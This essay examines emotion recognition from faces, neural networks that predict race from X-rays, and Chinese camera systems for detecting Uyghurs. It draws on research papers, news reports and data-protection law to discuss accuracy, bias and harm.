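The best evidence that some facial expressions are shared across cultures comes from the Google system. *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (Cowen, Keltner and co-authors, 2020) used it to label 16 kinds of expression in six million public videos from 144 countries. Other networks labelled the context of each video, such as a wedding, a practical joke or a fireworks display. The researchers calculated which expressions went with which contexts in each of 12 world regions.

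Expressions labelled "awe" were more common in videos with fireworks, "triumph" in sporting events and "amusement" in practical jokes. About 70% of these associations held across all the regions. Because a network that processes video might use people's faces to identify the context, the researchers repeated the analysis on three million more videos, taking the context only from titles and descriptions. They found a similar but somewhat weaker pattern.

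The study's scale is a real advance on photographs of posed faces, and its findings count against the idea that each culture invents its own expressions. The study is much weaker evidence of what the people in the videos felt, because nobody asked them. Alan Cowen, the lead author, told Scientific American, in *A Smile at a Wedding and a Cheer at a Soccer Game*, that "we don't know what somebody's feeling based on their facial muscle movements". He added that the same expression at a sporting event might accompany a more positive experience in one culture than in another.

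The names of the expressions are also less well supported than the patterns. English-speaking annotators in India supplied the labels, giving 273,599 ratings to 186,744 clips, an average of fewer than two per clip. Barrett objects that the annotators had to choose emotion words like "anger" rather than descriptions like "scowl". They also saw the surrounding video with one face highlighted. An annotator who could see a stadium might call a shouting face triumphant, and the network would learn to call similar faces triumphant wherever they appear. People at sporting events around the world would still be making similar faces, but the label "triumph" would be based partly on the setting.

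A later study, *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, included the missing self-reports. It compared 45,231 videos of people's reactions in North America, Europe and Japan with the feelings they reported, and identified 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguish emotional experiences. Faces therefore carry some information about feelings, as the meta-analysis also found. But, as with the business graduates' personality scores, such a pattern may reveal little about any one person.

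### What a vision-language model looks at

A company can also ask a vision-language model how the person in a photograph feels. These models learned from pictures with captions, in which people often call a scowling person angry, whether or not that person was.

*Reading Smiles* (Tsangko, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues, 2025) examined what such models rely on. The researchers tested models of several sizes on faces from AffectNet, a large collection of internet pictures that human annotators had labelled with emotions. They also labelled whether each person's teeth were visible, and found that the models' performance shifted consistently with tooth visibility. Visible teeth are a proxy that works for broad smiles but fails for closed-mouth smiles and grimaces. Barrett and colleagues warn that babies who tell smiling faces from scowling ones may also only be noticing teeth.

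Tsangko and colleagues then questioned the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, about its ratings of how pleasant and how intense each person's emotion was. Eyebrow position explained much of its reasoning, and its ratings were highly consistent with the features it described. Ratings can be consistent without being valid, as when software consistently marks frowning students as disengaged. A model's description of its reasoning may also differ from the process that produced the answer.

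GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models are far more capable. They can also analyze the whole scene, which answers part of Barrett's criticism. In the study of professional actors, people judged the same faces differently once they knew the story behind them. Similarly, a model is more likely to interpret a driver's frown correctly if the image also shows a broken-down car. But a higher score on AffectNet would still show only closer agreement with its annotators. Showing that a newer model detects feelings would require testing it against what people say they feel.

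The models also learn annotators' prejudices. Nazanin Andalibi, who studies emotion technology at the University of Michigan, told Scientific American that some earlier algorithms kept associating Black faces with negative emotions no matter how much the person smiled. Cowen and Prasad report that their system performed consistently across demographic groups, but that check used similar labels, so it could not reveal a bias the annotators shared. Culture also affects how people describe faces. People from some societies, such as the Hadza of Tanzania, often name what the person is doing, such as "looking", rather than an emotion.

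Systems that read emotions from faces are particularly likely to misread disabled people. Facial anatomy varies, and some people lack certain muscles. Someone with partial facial paralysis may be unable to make the standard smile even when happy. Barrett and colleagues also found at most weak evidence that people blind from birth spontaneously make the expected expressions. An interview system that rewards smiling would mark both groups down for something unrelated to the job.

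### Happy, sad or angry at the ticket barrier

Network Rail, the public body that owns Britain's railway infrastructure and runs its largest stations, tested AI cameras at eight stations over about two years, including London Euston, London Waterloo and Manchester Piccadilly. WIRED reported the details in June 2024, drawing on documents that the campaign group Big Brother Watch had obtained through a freedom of information request. Much of the testing was for safety, such as detecting trespassers on the tracks and overcrowded platforms.

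One part of the trials dealt with what the documents called passenger demographics. A camera near the ticket barriers captured an image when someone crossed an invisible line. The images went to Rekognition, Amazon's image analysis service, which estimated the person's age range and gender and whether they looked happy, sad or angry. According to the documents, the results could be used to measure passenger satisfaction and help increase revenue from advertising and shops.

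Network Rail did not answer WIRED's questions about emotion detection. It said in a general statement that it uses technology to protect passengers, staff and infrastructure, acts proportionately and complies with the law. The head of Purple Transform, a company that worked on the trials, said that the emotion and demographic analysis was dropped during the trials and that no images were stored while it was running.

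The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, had already warned organisations about emotion analysis in October 2022, without singling out Network Rail. It said that the technology was immature and might never work, and that the regulator had yet to see a system that satisfied data protection law.

Amazon also warns customers in its documentation that Rekognition's emotion labels describe how a face looks and should not be treated as what the person feels. Using them to measure satisfaction means inferring a feeling from the look, and then an opinion of the station from the feeling. A passenger at a ticket barrier may be frowning because of a missing ticket, a bad day at work or the sun. Averaging over thousands of passengers would remove some of this noise, but not the effect of things that influence many of them at once, such as the weather or the day of the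 week.

An individual label posed little risk to passengers if nobody kept it. But they could not realistically opt out, since the camera was between them and the train. The age and gender estimates, which are far more reliable than those of emotion, also had an obvious commercial use in deciding which advertisements to show and when.

### Emotion software at work

An error matters more to an employee because their employer knows who they are. The Decoder's *Pseudoscientific emotion AI is invading the workplace, an Atlantic report shows* describes how the journalist Ellen Cushing ran a service called MorphCast during a meeting with her boss. The service classified her as generally "amused", "determined" and "interested", but occasionally "impatient". Cushing could compare the result with what she remembered feeling, which a manager who received the same report about somebody else could not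 do.

Similar products are already in use. In April 2026, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection published *Workplace surveillance tools*, an analysis of a bill to stop employers inferring workers' emotions. The analysis mentions Affectiva, a company that combines facial expressions with measurements such as heart rate and eye movements. A union federation told the committee that software from Verint had monitored the voices of call centre workers for the insurers MetLife and Humana, and had reported to supervisors which workers needed the most prompting to sound happy. The committee considers it an open question whether such tools work as advertised.

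Patents suggest what companies may want to build next, though many patented ideas never become products. The Irish Times' *Workplace mood-monitoring tech may not be something to smile about* (2026) names Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and Meta among the companies interested in data on how people feel at work. 404 Media's *Meta Patents AI Device That Tracks Your Emotions* reports on a Meta patent application, published in July 2026, for a device that records the wearer's voice and surroundings all day and analyses the wearer's mood, with the stated purpose of suggesting suitable workouts.

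Snap, the company behind Snapchat, has described a system that could infer employees' attitudes from their facial expressions. According to The Daily Upside's *Snap Patent Brings Emotion Detection to Workplace Surveillance*, it could treat a smile as a sign of a positive attitude and a furrowed brow as a sign of a negative one. It could then enter "tiredness, negative attitude to work, stress, anger, disrespect" in an employee's record to help the employer decide whom to promote and whom to lay off.

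Such a system could penalise people for thinking hard. In *Automated Emotion Recognition in the Workplace*, a study of patents of this kind, Boyd and Andalibi (2023) warn that the technology's failures can be invisible and can distort important decisions about staff. A correct reading can also do harm if it reveals resentment of a manager that an employee has chosen to keep private by staying polite.

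Employees who do find out about the monitoring will learn to smile at the camera, which makes their smiles an even less reliable sign of how they feel. Tech Brew describes "convincing a bot you're always cheerful" as a new part of the job. The EU has banned emotion recognition at work since 2025, except for medical or safety reasons. No federal law in the United States does the same, and few states make employers tell their staff about electronic monitoring.

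### Outside the list

The GDPR's list of special category data does not include emotions, and it covers biometric data only when they are used to identify someone. A camera can sort faces into happy, sad and angry without identifying anyone. Britain kept the same wording after it left the EU, so a trial like Network Rail's can analyse the faces of everyone who passes a barrier without processing special category data.

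Under the ordinary rules, the operator still needs a legal basis and has to tell people what it is doing, because a recognisable picture of a passenger is personal data even if the software deletes it within a second. But the operator does not need one of the ten exceptions in Article 9, such as explicit consent, which would be almost impossible to obtain at a ticket barrier.

The technology could often identify people as well, though this makes no legal difference. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, for example, built its detector of facial movements from a network designed for face recognition.

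An emotion score is even harder to correct than an inferred illness, because nobody can measure the feeling afterwards. If an employee who was calm disputes the label "angry", the employer can reply that it accurately recorded the software's output.

The nearest category on the list is health. A diagnosis of depression is health data, but a label of "sad" normally is not. The psychologist Jeffrey Cohn, who reviewed the study of six million videos before publication, told Scientific American that software could measure the severity of depression in a clinical interview but could not detect it in people on the street. An employer that logs "sad", "tired" and "stressed" every working day for six months has a record that falls between a single label and a diagnosis. Each entry alone may not be health data, but together they could support an inference about an employee's mental health.

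## Race predicted from X-rays

Hospitals have a good ground truth for race because they can ask their patients, whereas most emotion labels can't be checked against what the person felt. Neural networks can predict patients' answers very accurately from an X-ray. Radiologists can't, and nobody has fully explained how the networks do it.

### Sex from a photograph of the eye

In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (2017), Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues at Google trained neural networks to estimate the risk of heart disease without a blood test. They used photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, from 284,335 patients. The networks distinguished men from women with an AUC of 0.97 and estimated age to within about three years, though doctors had not thought that retinal photographs contained this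 information. The networks also inferred ethnicity with moderate to good accuracy.

To find out how, the researchers made attention maps, which highlight the parts of an image that contribute most to a prediction. Eye doctors reviewed maps for 100 images without knowing what each network was predicting. For sex, the maps mostly highlighted the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. This suggests where the information is, but doesn't show how men's and women's optic discs differ. The maps also came from smaller, weaker networks than those used for the main results.

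### Race from nine sets of scans

*AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) tested whether neural networks could predict race from nine collections of medical images. The three largest together contain chest X-rays of about 209,000 patients: MIMIC-CXR from a Boston hospital, CheXpert from Stanford, and a private collection from Emory University in Atlanta. The others contain chest CT scans, mammograms, and X-rays of hands and necks.

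The researchers defined race as "a social, political, and legal construct" and used patients' self-reported race as the ground truth. They included only Asian, Black and White patients. There were too few Native Americans to analyse, and the collections recorded Hispanic patients inconsistently.

The AUC for predicting race was 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for CT scans, and 0.81 for mammograms. Networks trained on one hospital's chest X-rays did almost as well on another's, so they are unlikely to have learned only features specific to one hospital, as Leuner's classifier could have learned to tell dating sites apart.

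About 17% of the Boston patients are Black. If the network's scores for Black patients and for other patients follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.97 means that some threshold would classify 91% of each group correctly. Among 1,000 such patients, the network would flag 154 of the 170 Black patients and wrongly flag 76 of the other 830. Two thirds of the people it flagged would be Black, whereas about one in eight of the men flagged by the one-photograph dating-site model would be gay.

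### Ruling out the obvious proxies

Gichoya and colleagues measured how well each likely proxy predicted race by itself, and whether the network still worked without it. Body mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, barely better than guessing. Diagnoses gave at most 0.61, and the network still reached 0.94 on X-rays with no recorded disease. Age, sex, disease and build together gave only 0.65.

Black patients have denser bones on average, and dense bone looks brighter on an X-ray. The researchers therefore clipped the brightest parts of the images, but the AUC for Black patients stayed at 0.96 in the Boston data and about 0.94 in the Stanford data. They acknowledge that some bone may have remained visible.

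A network trained on data with an equal distribution of diseases had an AUC of only 0.75. A smaller training set might explain this, but disease may also contribute more to the predictions than the other tests suggest.

The researchers then degraded the images. Adding noise reduced the AUC to between 0.74 and 0.80, and blurring reduced it to between 0.64 and 0.72. A filter that removes broad shapes and keeps fine texture reduced it much less. Networks still performed well when trained on images filtered so heavily that the team's radiologists could no longer tell they were X-rays. When the images were divided into a three-by-three grid, most single squares were almost as informative as the whole image, so a marker in one corner can't explain the result.

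"We don't know how the machines are detecting race," Gichoya told Emory University (2022). *Cross-modal bias in medical vision-language models*, a review published in August 2026, still describes this as unexplained.

### How hospitals take the pictures

Models seem to predict race partly from how hospital staff take X-rays. Patients who can stand usually face the detector, so the beam enters through the back, while staff often X-ray patients in bed from the front. If one racial group is more often X-rayed in bed, the direction of the beam becomes a proxy for race. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) cites a 2024 study in which William Lotter found that view position was a major contributor to race prediction. Lotter also reported that correcting for such factors reduced underdiagnosis bias, the tendency of software to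 wrongly call ill people healthy more often in some groups than in others.

Scanner settings are another possible explanation. Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, reduced each image to a count of the pixels in each shade of grey, which removes every shape. These counts alone predicted race with an AUC of up to 0.77. But scanner settings can't be the whole explanation, because the AUC was still 0.99 when the researchers used full images from one model of scanner and controlled for voltage and exposure.

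*RadDiff* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used an AI system to describe how X-rays that a classifier had confidently labelled White differed from those it had confidently labelled Asian. The descriptions included the positions of breathing tubes and of implanted ports for injecting drugs, which may depend on each hospital's usual practice. Seven of the top ten descriptions of the Asian set stressed that the lungs looked normal, but none of the top ten for the White set did.

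Shen and colleagues' evidence is too weak to support their conclusion that race prediction is largely driven by non-biological factors. Their system can only report differences that can be described in words, and on a benchmark with known answers its first suggestion was right less than half the time. Breathing tubes, one such factor, also can't explain how a network predicts race from one ninth of an X-ray, since that part may not contain a tube.

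### Can a social category be in the pixels?

Race is a social category. Gichoya and colleagues agree, and note that people vary more genetically within races than between them. But a social category can still have physical correlates. Nationality, for example, is a legal status, but an accent often reveals it because people tend to speak like those they grew up with. In the United States, the race that people report is related to their ancestry, where they live, what work they do and which illnesses they get. It may also be related to how a hospital treats them. Any of these could leave traces in an X-ray, and a network trained to predict the race patients report will use whatever traces help it do so.

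The high AUCs are good evidence that the networks can predict how American patients identify themselves. Because the labels did not measure a biological category, the AUCs are not evidence that the networks detect one. The researchers know which answer the network predicts, but not which physical differences it relies on. This is a difficult case for scholars who want to restrict inferences that lack a conceptual grounding, because the inference is accurate even though no one can give a grounding for it.

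If the networks were detecting a biological kind, they should also work in other countries. In *Lost in Translation*, Bachina, Garin and colleagues (2026) trained separate networks to predict sex, age and race from American chest X-rays, then tested them on seven collections from Brazil, India, Japan, Spain, China and Vietnam. The sex and age networks did well on most of these collections. The race networks worked well on American images from other hospitals, but their predictions abroad differed substantially from the racial makeup expected from national censuses.

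The foreign collections did not record each patient's race, and hospital patients may differ from the general population, so the comparison is uncertain for Brazil and Spain. This matters much less for India, Japan, China and Vietnam, where over 99% of people would count as "Asian" under American census categories, so nearly every prediction should have been "Asian". Unfamiliar scanners could have made the race networks less accurate, but the sex and age networks still mostly worked on images from those scanners. If the scanners disrupted only the race predictions, those predictions probably depend heavily on how hospitals take X-rays.

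Heart ultrasound shows a similar pattern. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that networks predicted age and sex accurately across institutions, but their predictions of race were less accurate and generalised poorly. Its experiments suggest that the networks predicted race through other characteristics known to differ between racial groups.

The categories are also crude. In an interview that Medical Xpress (2023) republished, the Stanford researcher James Zou points out that "Asian" on a medical form covers people of both Indian and Japanese descent, while AI models often place patients on a continuous spectrum of ancestry. A model that outputs only one of three labels may therefore contain finer information about descent than the label suggests.

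*When algorithms infer gender* also reports critics' worry that classifying race by algorithm makes it look biological again. A label like "Black, 97%" on a scan would encourage that misreading. The label "likely to identify as Black in an American hospital" is clumsier but describes what the network predicts.

### Do diagnostic models use this information?

Unlike the companies that built cameras to detect Uyghurs, hospitals have little reason to predict race from images. The more common concern is that software built to diagnose disease from X-rays also learns to detect race. By May 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration had approved 882 devices that use AI, 671 of them for radiology, according to MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*.

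In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied CheXzero, a vision-language model trained on chest X-rays and radiologists' reports about them. Its developers did not give it labels for disease, race or sex. Yang and colleagues left the model unchanged and trained a simple classifier on the numbers it produces internally for each image. On 480 X-rays with balanced groups, the classifier identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.78 and women with an AUC of 0.92. Three radiologists with over ten years of experience identified sex well, but did barely better than guessing on race.

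CheXzero was about as good as radiologists at finding several conditions, but its performance varied more between demographic groups than theirs did. It wrongly classified patients as healthy more often if they were women, young or Black, and especially Black women. Yang and colleagues suggest that the demographic information in the model could explain these differences.

However, a model can encode a patient's race without using it. Sutariya and Petersen describe earlier research by Ben Glocker and colleagues, who found that diagnostic models encoded race about as strongly as a network trained on everyday pictures rather than for a medical task. They add that the underdiagnosis of Black patients found in earlier studies tends to disappear after researchers account for age, sex and disease. Gichoya and colleagues write that models "appear to make use of this capability", but this goes beyond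 their evidence, because they tested whether networks could learn to predict race, not whether diagnostic software relied on it.

Using one threshold for all patients may cause some of the gaps. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) examined 117 chest X-ray models. None had a significant racial difference in AUC within the Boston or Stanford collections, but at a shared threshold, false alarm rates differed significantly by race in 107 of the models on the Boston data and in 54 on the Stanford data. A model can rank patients equally well within each group and still give one group systematically higher scores, which leads to more false alarms for that group at the same threshold. Yang and colleagues also used one threshold for everybody, so the gaps they found don't show that CheXzero recognises a patient's race and then diagnoses the patient differently.

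Sutariya and Petersen tried to remove racial information from a diagnostic model by cropping the X-rays to the lungs. On images from Stanford, this reduced the AUC for race from 0.62 to 0.59 with almost no loss in diagnostic performance. On images from Boston, the source of the training data, cropping didn't affect race prediction. Blacking out everything around the lungs reduced the Stanford AUC to 0.57 but made diagnosis worse. A new network trained on the original images could still predict race more accurately, because these AUCs measure only how much racial information a diagnostic model retains.

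### Health data that also carry ethnicity

The GDPR sets stricter rules for a list of sensitive data categories. A patient's X-ray is already covered as health data, and ethnic origin is a separate category on the list. A hospital can rely on the exception for medical care when it checks the X-ray for pneumonia, but predicting the patient's ethnicity is a different purpose. A patient who agreed to a chest X-ray may have declined to state their ethnicity on the hospital's form.

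Even if a hospital deletes the race field from a patient's file before sharing it, a neural network can still predict race from the scan. Some of the retinal photographs used by Poplin and colleagues had gone through "Safe Harbor", an American procedure for removing a fixed list of identifiers, such as names, from health records, and the networks could still infer ethnicity from them. Gichoya and colleagues doubt that developers could make images "colorblind" in practice, because their models still predicted race after the images were cropped, filtered or made noisy.

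Predicting race from X-rays matters most when a scan is separated from its patient. A doctor who is with the patient gains nothing from the prediction, but an insurer that is not allowed to ask about ethnicity could predict it from the scans attached to a claim. Even a customer who found out would struggle to contest a wrong prediction, because no expert can identify the feature in the scan that caused the error.

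Lawyers could respond by treating every X-ray as data revealing ethnic origin. This would add little protection in hospitals, since the law already protects the scans as health data, but the same reasoning would also cover many ordinary photographs. The Council of Europe avoids that result by making the status of a picture depend on the purpose of the processing. But its approach leaves a gap for models like CheXzero, whose users ask only about disease. Such a model could pick up on race and make more mistakes for Black patients as a result, without anyone having asked it to infer ethnicity.

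A radiologist checking the results could not tell from the images that the software makes more errors for some racial groups. Finding this requires comparing error rates between groups, which is why Gichoya and colleagues recommend that medical image collections include self-reported race where possible. A hospital that deletes this information to protect its patients can no longer check whether its software misses disease more often in some groups. In the EU, a hospital that wants to record ethnicity for such a check needs one of the ten exceptions in Article 9 of the GDPR.

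## Cameras built to flag Uyghurs

Chinese police forces have sought software that infers ethnicity from street cameras so that they can act on the result, whereas Gichoya and colleagues predicted race from X-rays to find out whether software could do it. The police forces' main target is the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people of about 11 million from Xinjiang in northwestern China. By 2019, according to estimates cited by a UN panel, China was holding up to a million members of Xinjiang's Muslim minorities in camps. The government calls the camps training centres and says they combat Islamic extremism.

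### Half a million checks in one month

In April 2019, The New York Times reported that police were using cameras to look for Uyghurs far outside Xinjiang, including in the wealthy cities of Hangzhou and Wenzhou. The most detailed evidence came from Sanmenxia, a city on the Yellow River, where a system ran 500,000 checks in a month on whether residents were Uyghur. The Ministry of Public Security did not answer the Times's questions, according to Hong Kong Free Press (2019), which covered the story.

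Gizmodo's *‘Automated Racism’* describes the system's database, which had tags for gender, sunglasses and "rec_uygur". The software set this last tag 2,834 times and stored a picture with each entry. (Gizmodo also writes that police identified Uyghurs 500,000 times, but that is the number of checks.)

By these figures, the software wrongly flagged at most about six in every thousand faces. But most of the flags may still have been wrong. If one face in 1,000 belonged to a Uyghur, the cameras scanned 500 Uyghur faces, so at least 2,334 of the 2,834 flags, or 82%, were false. If the share was one in 200, most of the flags could have been right. The reports don't give the true share. They also count flags, not people, so someone who passed the same camera every morning could account for dozens of flags.

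Almost two dozen other police departments in 16 provinces and regions wanted similar software, according to The China Project's *'Automated racism'*. IPVM, an American company that researches video surveillance, found 12 government projects from 2018 and 2019 that required Uyghur detection. The buyers included police in Beijing's Chaoyang district, a court in Guangxi and an armed police unit in Qingdao. A tender doesn't show whether the supplier installed what the buyer asked for, so the Sanmenxia database is better evidence of actual use.

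In the expert report *Uyghur Surveillance & Ethnicity Detection Analytics in China*, Healy (2021), IPVM's government director, traces demand for these cameras to official standards. In a 2017 draft, the Ministry of Public Security asked for "Ethnicity recognition: (Uyghur/Non-Uyghur)". A similar national standard from the same year specifies "ethnicity" and "skin color" without naming a group. According to Biometric Update, IPVM said the camera makers Hikvision, Dahua and Uniview co-wrote that standard, which Dahua denies.

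The 2017 draft required only 70% accuracy. If that meant wrongly flagging 30% of people who aren't Uyghur, Sanmenxia's cameras would have produced about 150,000 false alarms in the month. Either the city's software was much better than the draft required, or its operators set a much stricter threshold.

### What the manufacturers' documents show

Face recognition identifies people by comparing their faces with stored pictures. An ethnicity detector labels people by ethnicity without identifying them, and Healy points out that its developers need thousands of faces already sorted by ethnicity. Wang and Kosinski's use of an ordinary recognition network suggests that the engineering is easier than Healy implies. But somebody still has to supply the labels, so a company is unlikely to build an ethnicity detector by accident.

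In January 2018, the technology company Huawei and the face recognition company Megvii tested whether their products worked together. Huawei supplied the cameras, servers and storage, and Megvii supplied the software. IPVM's *Huawei / Megvii Uyghur Alarms* (2020) shows the test report, which lists a "Uyghur alert" among the "basic functions" that passed. IPVM found the report, marked confidential, on Huawei's website and shared it with The Washington Post. Harwell and Dou's article for the Post, *Huawei tested AI software that could recognize Uighur minorities and alert police* (2020), explained that the software could send an alarm to the authorities when a camera identified a Uyghur.

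Huawei deleted the report and told IPVM that it was "simply a test" with no real-world application. Megvii said its products were not designed to target or label ethnic groups, but would not discuss the document on the record. China's Foreign Ministry called IPVM's account "purely slander".

The report doesn't show that anyone bought the combined system, so Huawei's first answer may be true. Megvii's answer is harder to believe, since its software passed a test of this function. Huawei later added that it does not develop systems that identify people by ethnic group, but Healy cites a July 2018 patent application by Huawei and the Chinese Academy of Sciences for a system that classifies passers-by as Uyghur or Han, China's majority ethnicity.

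Dahua, the world's second-largest maker of surveillance cameras, had published code with a setting for Uyghurs. After an engineer pointed this out in November 2020, the company removed the code and said it did not sell products with an "ethnicity-focused recognition function". Three months later, the Los Angeles Times' *Major camera company can sort people by race* (2021) described support documents for Dahua's police platform that offered a "real-time warning for Uighurs" and another for "non-local Uighurs". Dahua did not respond, and the newspaper could not establish whether any police force had used the warnings.

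A guide to another Dahua tool lists "Uighurs with hidden terrorist inclinations" among the people it can track. The criteria are unknown, and no collection of photographs could provide a ground truth for a hidden inclination. Dahua's code could also detect beards, and Healy notes that full beards and visits to mosques have reportedly been enough to put people in this category.

Hikvision, the largest manufacturer, has repeatedly said that it abandoned the technology. It demonstrated "ethnic minority" detection at a conference in 2018. In 2019, IPVM found a Hikvision camera on sale that could classify people as Uyghur or Han with a claimed accuracy of at least 90%, and Hikvision deleted the camera's page. IPVM's *Hikvision Admits Minority Recognition, Now Claims Canceled* reports that the company then told a Danish newspaper it had "removed the function", but would not clarify whether this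 included Uyghur detection. An extract published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre describes a Hikvision programming guide that still included the question "are they an ethnic minority" until IPVM asked about it.

In July 2022, Hikvision again said that it had stopped. The China Project's *Hikvision still sells Uyghur-tracking surveillance cameras, and they use NVIDIA chips* (2023) describes a $6 million contract from that December, in which Chengmai County, on the island of Hainan, specified a Hikvision product with Uyghur detection as part of its "Standard Configuration". The article originally said that Hikvision had won the contract, but it was corrected to say that another supplier had. Officials could have copied the specification from an old catalogue. The contract is therefore strong evidence that the county still wanted Uyghur detection, but weaker evidence that Hikvision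 still supplied it.

The next dispute concerned a project at Minjiang University in Fujian province. IPVM asked Hikvision about a system of "fasting month" alerts for "ethnic minority students", presumably meant to find Muslims observing Ramadan. Hikvision confirmed in its *Partner Letter* (2023) that a subsidiary was the general contractor, but said that it and the university had left the features out because they conflicted with human rights principles. It added that none of its products offered ethnic minority recognition.

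Healy found related functions at several other companies. A guide from Alibaba's cloud division included the question "Is [the face] Uyghur?" in a service for screening pictures and videos online, so the inference could help censors as well as police. The camera maker Tiandy offered "race" analysis with four possible results: "yellow", "black", "white" and "the Uyghurs". Three of these labels are colours and the fourth is one of China's ethnic minorities, so the list makes more sense as a set of people a customer might want to find than as a classification of humanity.

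### Photographs of 300 students

University researchers have published work on the same classification problem. The survey of earlier work in *DeepEthnic* (Huri, David and Netanyahu, 2019) lists a neural network that sorted faces into Han, Uyghur and non-Chinese with an average accuracy of 99%. Such figures depend heavily on which groups are chosen. Another classifier in the survey was 99% accurate at separating African from Caucasian faces, but when its developers added three more groups, it recognised only 7% of Indian faces. Street cameras used to detect Uyghurs will also film Kazakhs, Uzbeks and foreign visitors, whom a test with three categories may not include.

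The most disputed study is *Facial feature discovery for ethnicity recognition*, which four academics in China and one in Australia published in a Wiley journal in 2018. They used more than 7,000 photographs of 300 Uyghur, Tibetan and Korean students at Dalian Minzu University, a Chinese university for ethnic minorities. IPVM's *PRC Minority Ethnicity Recognition Research Targeted Uyghurs, Breached Ethical Standards* describes the photographs as frontal portraits in ideal lighting. Accuracy was highest, at 78%, with a T-shaped area covering the eyes, nose and mouth. Guessing among three equal groups would give 33%.

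Coda Story found no evidence that police or surveillance companies had used the results, but the researchers had mentioned border control and public security as applications. The journal's editor replied to critics that any technology could have unexpected malicious uses. Wiley also argued that face recognition research benefits from including people who aren't white. That is a good reason to test whether software recognises individual Uyghurs as reliably as anyone else, but this study aimed to identify their ethnicity.

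Curtin University in Australia, where one of the researchers worked, later concluded that he had not obtained informed consent or the required ethics approval. The students' consent form described the research as non-commercial but omitted its purpose, which was to identify ethnicities. In September 2021, Needham reported for Reuters that Curtin had asked for a retraction. Wiley instead removed the university's name in a 2022 note under the study's title, where it also stated that Dalian Minzu University had approved the ethics and consent procedures. IPVM reports that the approval letter was dated two months after the researchers submitted the study.

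Wiley's *Expression of Concern* (2020), a formal warning to readers, questions when the photographs were taken, because the researchers gave the date as 2014 but pictures from the same collection had apparently appeared in a 2010 article. The *Correction to “Expression of Concern”* (March 2024) added an earlier student thesis to the evidence but did not retract the study. The engineering association IEEE did retract a separate study based on the same faces, after the database had been deleted and its authors had not said whether they had consent.

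Proper consent would have protected the 300 students, but the main objection is that a detector trained on their faces also works on other Uyghurs, for whom no student could consent.

### Harm at any level of accuracy

If a Uyghur woman walks past a camera in Sanmenxia and the software labels her correctly, police learn where she was and when. Under their government's policies, this can have serious consequences. Zuhre, a Uyghur exile in Turkey, told The China Project that in Xinjiang she was afraid to visit friends in case the cameras around their apartment buildings set off an alarm and police questioned her for hours.

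If the software labels a Han man as Uyghur, he gets the same attention until he shows his identity card, which states his ethnicity. A member of another Muslim minority may find it harder to end the encounter. People also mistake members of other groups for Uyghurs. IPVM had to correct an article on Uyghur detection that it had illustrated with a picture of a Hui man.

A more accurate detector would wrongly flag fewer Han men, but it would also find more Uyghurs and save police time, making it easier to watch a whole population. The usual remedy for a biased classifier, better training data from the people it misreads, would therefore make things worse here.

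The cameras also harm Uyghurs whom they never flag. Someone who knows the police are looking for her ethnicity may avoid a mosque or a friend's street, and she cannot know whether a camera missed her. Maya Wang of Human Rights Watch told IPVM that flagging Uyghurs goes beyond racial profiling because it is "specific targeting of one group of people" to persecute them. That objection would apply however accurate the detector was.

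Some people try to avoid detection by passing as Han. ChinaFile's *‘Because There Were Cameras, I Didn’t Ask Any Questions’* (2020) describes Vera Zhou, a University of Washington student who scanned her identity card and looked into the camera at a shopping centre checkpoint in Xinjiang in 2019, setting off an alarm. She then remembered that outside her own police precinct she was supposed to act like a wealthy Han student who had forgotten her card. Her identity record, rather than an ethnicity detector, probably triggered the alarm. But pretending to have forgotten the card helps only if police need it to learn her ethnicity, and a camera that infers ethnicity from the face removes that need.

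### A sensitive fact that the state already has

Chinese identity cards record ethnicity, so the government learns nothing from the inference that it couldn't look up. But the camera lets police infer the ethnicity of a stranger in a crowd without stopping anyone. A law that protects secret facts from disclosure is poorly suited to this problem.

China's Personal Information Protection Law took effect in November 2021, after most of the documents about Uyghur detection were written. A 2020 draft named race and ethnicity as examples of sensitive information. The final Article 28 omits them but includes "specific identity", a vague term that might cover ethnicity. The omission matters less than it would in the GDPR, because the Chinese law's examples only illustrate its general test of potential harm. A record that places a Uyghur at a certain street corner at a certain time should meet that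 test.

But calling the record sensitive does little to restrain the police. Article 13 lets state bodies process personal data without consent when they need it for their legal duties, and Article 35 excuses them from telling people when notice would impede those duties. Article 26 allows cameras in public places, and the use of their images, for public security. Article 34 limits state bodies to their legal powers and to what is necessary, but a police bureau that considers Uyghurs a security risk can argue that watching them is necessary. If the bureau goes too far, it is up to other state authorities to order a correction. The Chengmai contract, which specified Uyghur detection, came 13 months after the law took effect.

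The GDPR leaves police work to a separate directive. The EU's newer rule on biometric categorisation instead restricts the inference itself.

### What is known since 2022

Most of the documents that name Uyghur detection date from 2017 to 2021, and the Chengmai contract is from December 2022. More recent evidence concerns surveillance in general. *Monitoring the Frontier* (Kondi, 2026), a study for the American research organisation C4ADS, maps purchases of surveillance technology in Xinjiang, Tibet, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong. It draws on more than 300,000 procurement records, according to *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"* (Tatlow and Feng, 2026). The study suggests that police probably haven't lost interest in monitoring Uyghurs, but a record of a camera purchase doesn't show whether the camera's software classifies faces by ethnicity.

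American sanctions have not stopped this trade. In October 2019, the United States restricted sales of American products to Hikvision, Dahua, Megvii and others over abuses in Xinjiang. Three years later, the Chengmai contract still specified Hikvision technology that ran on chips from the American company Nvidia. Nvidia said it could not control the "downstream sale of its products". Kondi concludes that the procurement networks in all four regions are built to stay ahead of sanctions and export controls. Introvigne (2026) notes in *The Paper Trail of Repression* that Kondi's study names the companies that supply them.

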